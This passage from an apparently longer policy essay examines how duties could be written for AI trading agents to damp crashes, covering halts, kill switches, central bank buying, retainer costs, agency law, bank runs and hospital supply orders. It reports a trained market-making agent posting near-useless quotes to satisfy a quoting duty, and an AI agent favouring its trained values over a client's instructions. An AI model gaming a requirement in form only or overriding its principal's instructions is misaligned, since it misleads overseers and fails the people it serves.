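| Require stabilizing conduct | Breeden, in part | Include public policy objectives in agents' goals | A research question, with no required action specified |

Even the last row may overstate what Breeden meant, because an objective that only penalized harmful trades would belong in the row above.

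### Halts and kill switches

Halts are easier for a regulator to adopt than a duty to trade. Nobody has to buy a falling asset, so there is no loss to compensate and no need to check whether a firm has enough capital. An exchange can also see at once whether trading has stopped. But a halt removes the liquidity that remains. In the earlier pension fund example, a halt after a 3% fall left the fund with 400 unsold shares worth about $39,000. If the fund needed that money the same day to repay a loan, it would have to sell another stock, which would spread the selling pressure. Halts can also discourage buyers in markets that stay open, as in August 2015, when hundreds of separate pauses made funds harder to value and hedge.

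A kill switch on a single agent works well if the agent is selling by mistake. But if the agent is a market maker, the switch cancels its bids. It may also leave a trade half finished, such as when the agent has bought a fund but not yet sold the stocks that would hedge it. Someone then has to decide whether to close the position, possibly while prices are still falling.

Breeden suggested guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". A regulator could also try to stop only the AI agents and let everyone else keep trading. Whether this helps depends on what the agents are doing. The invented figures below illustrate this for one minute of a falling market.

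| Shares | Agents mostly sell | Agents mostly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' sell orders | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Agents' bids | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Other traders' sell orders | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Other traders' bids | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Left unsold with agents trading | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Left unsold with agents switched off | 0 | 3,000 |

The switch removes the shortage of buyers in the first market but triples the shortage in the second. A regulator would need to know within seconds which market it was facing, and would need a reliable way to identify AI agents' orders. A label covering all algorithms would be too broad, because the switch would then shut out most professional market makers as well.

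A trading halt gives people time to think, but it does less for agents that have already processed the news. Unless someone changes their instructions or the information they receive, they may place the same orders when trading resumes. A halt is most useful when someone can correct the cause before trading resumes, for example by disconnecting a faulty model or withdrawing a false report. It is less useful when the agents are working as intended and there are too few buyers. An obligation to trade addresses that shortage, but it could do harm if an agent is malfunctioning, because the obligated firm would be buying from a seller that might not stop.

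### The central bank as buyer of last resort

A central bank can also intervene by buying assets. Hall contrasted measures that counter amplification at its source, such as higher capital requirements, with those that counter it once it appears, such as the "market intervention of autumn 2022". That September, the prices of UK government bonds, known as gilts, fell sharply. Pension funds that had used gilts to borrow money had to provide more collateral, and many sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. For 13 working days, the Bank of England offered to buy long-dated gilts. It bought about £19.3 billion of gilts and sold them over the following months.

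Unlike a market maker, a central bank can create the money it needs, so it cannot run out the way 13 of the NYSE's specialist firms did in 1987. It can also wait for prices to recover. But it usually acts over hours or days, and the flash crash of 2010 was over within minutes. Central banks also mostly buy government bonds. If they bought shares, they would face the market maker's problem of deciding whether a lower price was a mistake. They can instead lend to market makers, or help banks do so, as the Federal Reserve indicated it would in 1987, but the firms must still be willing to buy.

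In the Bank's latest report, the FPC found that hedge funds still borrow heavily to trade in government bond markets, where such a rescue might next be necessary. Their selling appeared to have contributed to a rise in French yields, though the wider effects were limited and the gilt market kept working well. Trading agents could add to this kind of selling if they followed similar strategies.

The prospect of a rescue creates moral hazard, meaning people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a trade with borrowed money earns $1 million in nine years out of ten and loses $15 million in the tenth. On average it loses $600,000 a year, so a sensible firm avoids it. If the firm expects the central bank to support prices and limit the loss to $5 million, it expects to earn an average of $400,000 a year. More firms then make the trade, and the next crash is larger.

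Even without information about central banks, an AI agent could learn to depend on their interventions. If its training data include several crashes in which bond prices recovered soon after an intervention, it may learn to borrow and buy when prices fall sharply. This would look stabilizing until the central bank did not act in a crash and the agent's losses forced it to sell. Developers could test for this dependence by simulating crashes without a rescue. Regulators could also require firms to hold larger reserves in advance. The FPC took a similar approach after 2022, when it recommended that the pension funds' leveraged strategies be able to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

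## How an obligation for AI agents could be written, and the objections

Breeden's idea of putting public objectives into agents' goals leaves open who would have to act, when, and with whose money. An exchange could enforce a rule only if the rule specified which agents have the duty, what triggers it, what they must do and up to what limit, what excuses them, and who pays. These details depend on how much the rule demands.

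The mildest version of the obligation requires an agent to avoid adding to a price move, for example by spreading a large sale over several days. A stronger version requires a market-making agent to keep quoting prices. The strongest requires an agent to trade against the move, up to a cap. The table gives one possible draft of each, with illustrative numbers.

| | Do not add to the move | Stay and keep quoting | Trade against the move |
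|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Every automated account, through its broker | Firms that sign a market-making contract | Firms that sign a contract and hold enough capital |
| Trigger | Agents' combined sales of a stock pass 20% of its daily volume | None: it applies all day | A 5% fall in ten minutes with no company announcement |
| Required act | Spread the remaining sales over several days | Bid for at least $100,000 of stock within 1% of the last price | Buy steadily for ten minutes and hold for a day |
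| Limit | No purchases required | $1 million of purchases a day | $10 million of purchases a day |
| Excuses | A debt the client must repay that day | Trading halts and data failures the exchange confirms | The same, and news that arrives during the ten minutes |
| Who pays | The client, through the delay | The exchange, through lower fees | The exchange, through a retainer |

### Who would have the duty

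Only the mildest version suits every agent. A retail customer with $5,000 in an account can wait a few days to finish selling, but can't support a market. If the duty applied only to large agents, a firm could avoid it by replacing one large agent with fifty small ones. Counting all of an owner's agents together would prevent that, but would still miss thousands of unrelated customers whose agents sell on the same signal. The trading limit that Kohli simulated avoids this problem because it depends on the agents' combined orders. In one setting, it takes effect when those orders pass 20% of daily volume and then holds them to 10%. Brokers could apply such a limit, since they already check customers' orders before sending them to an exchange.

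How an agent should avoid deepening a fall depends on the rule that makes it sell. Kohli simulated one market in which every agent sold when volatility rose. Giving the agents different settings made the worst falls 65% smaller, while spreading each sale over five days made them only 19% smaller. In another market, where every agent halved its client's holdings after a 15% loss, slower selling made the worst falls 34% smaller and different settings had no clear effect. A rule that prescribed one remedy for all agents would therefore work poorly for some of them.

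The excuse for clients who must repay a debt is humane, but it exempts investors who have borrowed to buy shares. Their forced sales are among the main reasons a crash deepens.

### Choosing a trigger

An obligation triggered by a price fall would apply whether the cause was panic or bad news. Measures of volatility are no better at identifying harmful trading. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a market in which each price change combines random news with a push from traders reacting to the previous change. Traders who follow the previous change extend it, while those who trade against it partly reverse it. The push is equally large in both cases, so the two markets have the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses. But when the push is as large as a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts an average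 of 6.3 periods if traders follow the previous change and 1.2 if they trade against it.

A regulator can tell the two markets apart by counting how often a fall follows a fall and a rise follows a rise. If the traders move prices half as much as typical news does, Aldridge's test needs about 17 price changes to be right 95% of the time, and more than 400 if they move prices a tenth as much. The test is too slow for a crash that lasts minutes, but it could help an exchange decide beforehand which stocks need an obligation. The exchange may often find that none do, since Aldridge found no net tendency for moves to continue in hourly prices of three crypto tokens from March 2024 to February 2026.

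### Making the required act count

A learning agent can meet a duty to quote while avoiding trades. In an existing simulation called JaxMARL-HFT, the trained market maker chose not to trade between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) reports that when researchers removed that option in preliminary tests, the agent learned on its own to post something close to stub quotes, placing most of its quotes several price steps outside the market, where nobody traded with them.

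Requiring more hours of quoting doesn't solve this. According to the same paper, registered market makers in London must quote for at least 90% of continuous trading during a mandatory period, while Deutsche Börse requires quotes for half of each day's trading hours, averaged over a month. An agent could meet either requirement with useless quotes unless the rules also set a minimum size and a maximum distance from the market price. An exchange could also reward the agent for shares it actually buys when prices fall. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that exchanges could offer rebates for supplying liquidity in volatile periods and tune them in simulations where both the exchanges and the market makers learn.

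A duty to buy also needs a minimum holding period. An agent that buys $10 million of stock and resells it ten seconds later has only passed the shares along, as high-frequency firms did with futures in May 2010.

The exchange should decide whether an excuse applies, because an agent that reads the news can nearly always find a reason for a falling price.

### What a $10 million purchase would cost

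Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent must buy $10 million of an asset after a sharp fall. There is a 40% chance that the price falls another 5%, which costs the agent's owner $500,000, and a 60% chance that it rebounds by 2%, which earns $200,000. The expected result is:

0.4 × (−$500,000) + 0.6 × $200,000 = −$80,000

Different odds can turn the loss into a profit.

| Chance of a further 5% fall | Expected result per event |
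|---|---|
| 10% | +$130,000 |
| 20% | +$60,000 |
| About 29% | Zero |
| 40% | −$80,000 |
| 50% | −$150,000 |
| 60% | −$220,000 |

When the chance of a further fall is below 29%, an owner who cares only about the expected result would buy without any obligation. As in the Glosten-Milgrom model, the obligation changes behaviour only when buying loses money on average.

To accept the contract, the owner would want more than the expected loss. Suppose three such events happen each year, and the agent sells each purchase before the next event. The expected loss is $240,000 a year. The owner also pays a bank $50,000 a year to keep a $10 million credit line open. If the events are independent, there is a 6.4% chance that all three purchases go badly and the owner loses $1.5 million. The owner therefore sets aside that amount and wants a 10% return on it, or $150,000 a year. These costs add up to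 a retainer of $440,000 a year, or about $147,000 per event.

The timing of the payment affects whether the agent stays in the market. If the exchange pays $147,000 after each purchase, the owner does better by refusing to buy whenever the chance of a further fall exceeds about 50%. If the exchange instead pays the full $440,000 at the end of the year, and only if the agent made every purchase, that threshold rises to about 91% at the year's last event. At the first event it is about 69%, because refusing then also spares the owner the two later purchases.

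Neither side knows the odds in advance, and the expected loss increases from $10,000 to $150,000 as the chance of a further fall rises from 30% to 50%. An exchange could let firms bid for the contract instead of setting the price itself. The lowest bid might come from a firm that doesn't expect to honour the contract, so bidders should post a deposit that they lose if they refuse to buy.

The purchase helps more in a stock that trades less. Kohli's simulation estimates an order's effect on the price by multiplying daily volatility by the square root of the order's share of daily volume. If daily volatility is 2%, buying $10 million of a stock that trades $500 million a day supports its price by about 0.3%. For a stock that trades $20 million a day, the effect is about 1.4%. A charge on trades to cover the retainer, spread over 250 trading days, would be less than four cents per $10,000 traded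 in the first stock and 88 cents in the second.

Traders who take liquidity should pay the charge. In Aldridge's model, someone who pays a fee to trade always loses money by trading against a crowd, because the crowd keeps pushing the price. A higher fee for everyone discourages people from joining the crowd, but makes opposing it even less attractive. A rebate for market makers solves this by paying them to take the other side. The model has no true value to anchor prices, so it leaves out investors who buy a stock because it has become cheap. In a real market, some of them would support the price without a retainer.

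### Clients who want to sell

When prices fall, an agent that manages a client's savings may owe that client an immediate sale. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires loyalty to the client. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions to serve a third party without the client's consent. Other investors, who would benefit from a slower fall, are such third parties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a similar duty to the companies that develop AI assistants.

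*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an AI agent that a user tells to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the agent's training. A human agent who put personal values first in this way would breach the duty of loyalty. An AI agent that held back a client's sale because its developer had trained it to protect the market would be doing much the same, and the client might never find out.

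A legal duty would answer much of this objection. Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal except when an action breaks the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws, and *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that agents with government power will do so even when someone instructs them not to. A broker already can't sell a client's shares during a trading halt, however urgently the client asks. But this defence covers only duties that the law imposes. A developer that chose on its own to train agents to stabilize markets would still face the loyalty problem, so Breeden's public objectives would be easier to defend if a regulator required them.

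These arguments give reasons for an agent to obey such a law, but not for legislators to pass one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) offers part of the case for passing one. If the law always favoured clients, they could keep their agents' profitable deals, disown the bad ones and leave other people with the costs. Agency law therefore also protects third parties, but mainly those who deal with the agent, by making clear whom the agent represents. Investors who lose money in a crash have usually never dealt with the agents that deepened it, so a market-wide duty would need a new legal basis.

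Disclosure would make the mildest version of the obligation easier to defend. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, do not currently extend to conversational AI, and proposes that an agent with such duties disclose conflicts of interest. A broker could warn customers that a large sale may take five days in a crash. The delay can cost a client money. If a client starts selling $100,000 of shares and the price drops each day by 2% of its starting level, selling a fifth each day brings in $96,000. On average, though, clients in Kohli's simulation gained the equivalent of about 0.4% a year from five-day selling, because slower sales moved prices less and cost less to carry out.

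The two stronger versions largely avoid this conflict if they apply only to firms that trade with their own money under contract.

### Falls that are justified

If a company has lost its largest customer, a duty to buy its shares delays the fall to the right price, and other people who buy during the delay pay too much. A cap on the purchase limits this harm. In the heavily traded stock above, the purchase holds the price up by only about 0.3%, so a justified fall of 5% would mostly still happen. But a cap low enough to prevent much distortion also leaves the purchase too small to do much against a panic.

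Buying in steps lets the price keep falling while the agent buys. Suppose the agent buys $2 million at $100 and another $2 million after each one-dollar fall, making its last purchase at $96. If the price ends at $95, the owner loses about $304,000 instead of $500,000. But if the price rebounds by 2% after the first purchase, the owner earns only $40,000, because the agent has bought only $2 million. With the original odds, the expected loss rises from $80,000 to about $98,000, because the agent buys the full amount only when the price keeps falling.

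Suspending the duty when news arrives also helps, though some informed traders will have sold before the announcement. The retainer has to cover the losses from those trades.

### Traders who see the buyer coming

Suppose everyone knows that an agent must buy up to $10 million of a stock once the price falls to $95, and must stop after ten minutes. Traders can sell 100,000 borrowed shares to the agent at $95 and wait. If the price slips to $93 when the buying stops, the traders buy the shares back and make $200,000, and the agent's owner has lost the same amount on those shares.

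Learning agents could discover such a strategy without instructions. In Aldridge's model, traders who pay fees profit only by trading ahead of predictable orders, which come from investors who follow the last price move. Whether the strategy spreads depends on how many traders start with it. In one setting, when 15% of the learning agents began by trading ahead of these investors, the share fell to about 1%. When 40% did, it rose to 98%, and the average run of falling prices grew from 2.6 periods to 3.6. The purchases a firm is obliged to make could be as predictable as these investors' orders.

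The exchange could hide the details by drawing the trigger and the amount at random each day from an agreed range and telling the agent only when the duty begins. The NYSE's hidden capital commitment schedules are a precedent for keeping a market maker's plans from other traders. Because of this secrecy, the owner can't plan as precisely and will ask for a larger retainer. Traders may recognize steady buying within a minute or two, so the pace should vary too.

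Traders who anticipate an agent's purchases can help. A trader who buys at $95.50 because an agent will start buying at $95 supports the price before the agent does, and with money other than the agent's. Kohli, whose simulation leaves out such traders, acknowledges that they could either soften a sell-off or trade ahead of it.

### Firms that stop at the same moment

Agents with identical obligations can all stop meeting them at once. Germany's solar inverters all had to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, and agents whose contracts ended at the same price or the same loss would leave a market just as abruptly. An exchange can instead end each firm's obligation at a different price move, for example between 3% and 7%, and at a different loss.

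This doesn't help if the firms leave because staying has become unprofitable for all of them. In one of Aldridge's examples, market makers earn 0.20 for each unit they absorb. They all leave when trend followers' capital reaches 0.51 in the model's units, and return only when it drops below 0.21. Conditions must therefore be much calmer to bring market makers back than to keep them. A rebate raises both thresholds. By Aldridge's formulas, paying 0.22 instead of 0.20 would keep the market makers from leaving however much capital trend followers had. That is encouraging for retainers, but the model's market makers hold each position for one period and never run out of money.

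Real firms can run out of money. A firm might sign the $10 million contract for each of 30 stocks because it expects only one or two of them to crash at a time. In a market-wide crash, all 30 contracts would take effect, and the firm would need $300 million. If prices then fell another 5%, it would lose $15 million, more than the $13.2 million it receives in retainers for the whole year. The other firms under contract would be in the same position.

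The exchange could require each firm to hold enough capital to cover all its contracts at once, which would make the retainers far more expensive. Or it could cap each firm's total purchases across all stocks, which would leave most stocks without support in a market-wide crash. With a total cap, the third version would address crashes in single stocks or small groups of stocks, and trading halts and central banks would still have to handle larger crashes.

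### Moving elsewhere and singling out AI

Traders can avoid a duty by moving to a market that doesn't impose one. Rauterberg describes US securities regulation as concentrated on public companies and the trading of their stock, with a much larger area regulated less closely. He suggests that AI may enlarge that area. A charge of a few cents per $10,000 is unlikely to drive many traders away. A limit on how fast they can sell is more likely to, because an unregulated market would be most useful to a client who wants to sell everything in a crash. Brokers could apply the same limit wherever they send a customer's orders, but not to assets the customer holds on an overseas crypto exchange.

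A separate rule for AI would also fail to cover people and simple programs that do the same harm. The selling rules in Kohli's simulation are fixed formulas, like those that portfolio insurers applied to $60 billion to $90 billion of shares before the 1987 crash. A firm could avoid an AI-only rule by replacing its model with a short program that sold at the same prices.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* points out that market makers' obligations assume a human decision-maker who can answer for withdrawing. This is a weak reason to give AI a separate duty, because exchanges already hold firms liable when their software fails to quote. The objection to treating AI differently is largely right, and a rule based on conduct would answer it. The rule could apply to any account that sells more than a certain amount automatically, or to any firm that signs a contract, whatever technology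 it uses. Requirements specific to AI could then cover problems that other traders don't have, such as a model update that changes thousands of customers' agents overnight.

### Agents that move bank deposits

In March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, as Fu and colleagues recall. AI agents could make such a run faster. But a bank run has no natural counterpart to the market maker. A trader who buys a falling share at $95 profits if it rises to $100, but a customer who deposits more money in a troubled bank can earn only interest, so doing this during a run would be reckless for almost any customer. In practice, central banks play the stabilizing role by lending to the bank.

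For a depositor, the equivalent of continuing to quote is leaving money in the bank, and banks already pay for this when they offer higher interest on fixed-term deposits. In the FRAIL experiments, early commitments to stay prevented many simulated runs. The price of such a commitment depends on how much of the deposit is insured. In the United States, federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a customer with less than that has little to lose by staying. Suppose a customer has $400,000 in one bank, which leaves $150,000 uninsured. If there is a 2% chance that the bank fails and uninsured depositors lose a fifth of their money, the expected loss from staying is $600. In calm times, a bank could pay the customer that much for a promise to give a week's notice before withdrawing. Once a run has begun, the chance of failure may be 50%, which would raise the price to $15,000.

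The mildest version would slow withdrawals, for example by making agents ask their owners first or wait a day before moving large sums. A limit that takes effect only in a crisis can start a run, because customers try to withdraw before it applies. In March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from US money market funds that were close to being allowed to block withdrawals, and the SEC later removed those limits. A delay that always applies would not give customers this reason to rush.

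A rule is not yet urgent. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will empty banks soon. Banks would also have to recognize an agent before they could slow it down. Two industry leaders told a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). Large banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization, according to EconoTimes' report of Barr's November speech. A reliable way to identify agents and check their owners' consent would help against both fraud and runs, so banks have reason to build one even if runs remain unlikely.

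### Agents that order supplies

Companies and hospitals can amplify a shortage by ordering more than they need. Suppose ten hospitals each use 100 boxes of a drug a week, and a factory problem cuts the supply from 1,000 boxes to 800. The supplier divides what it has in proportion to orders. If one hospital's AI agent orders 200 boxes while the others order 100 each, that hospital gets about 145, so every agent has a reason to double its order. When all of them do, each hospital gets 80 boxes, the same as if none had, but the supplier has orders for 2,000. It may expand production to meet demand that doesn't exist, and then face many cancellations when the shortage ends.

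A duty not to add to the shortage is easy to write here. The supplier or a regulator could limit each order to the hospital's recent use, which is a much better reference point than a past share price. If one hospital needs more because of an outbreak, it can show its patient numbers. The hospitals as a group lose nothing under the duty, since they get the same 80 boxes each without the inflated orders. But it has to cover all of them, because a hospital that held back alone would get fewer.

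An obligation to continue trading would require a supplier's agent to keep serving existing customers in proportion to their past purchases, instead of selling everything to the highest bidder. The supplier would give up some profit, but could be compensated in advance through long-term contracts.

To trade against the disturbance, an agent would have to use reserves. A hospital with 200 extra boxes could order 80 a week instead of 100 and cover the difference for ten weeks. If a box costs $50 and storage and financing cost 20% of its price each year, holding the reserve costs $2,000 a year. The hospital earns nothing when it draws the reserve down, and it risks running out if the shortage lasts longer than ten weeks. Its agent would therefore tend to keep the boxes and order more, unless a health authority paid for the reserve and set the conditions for using it.
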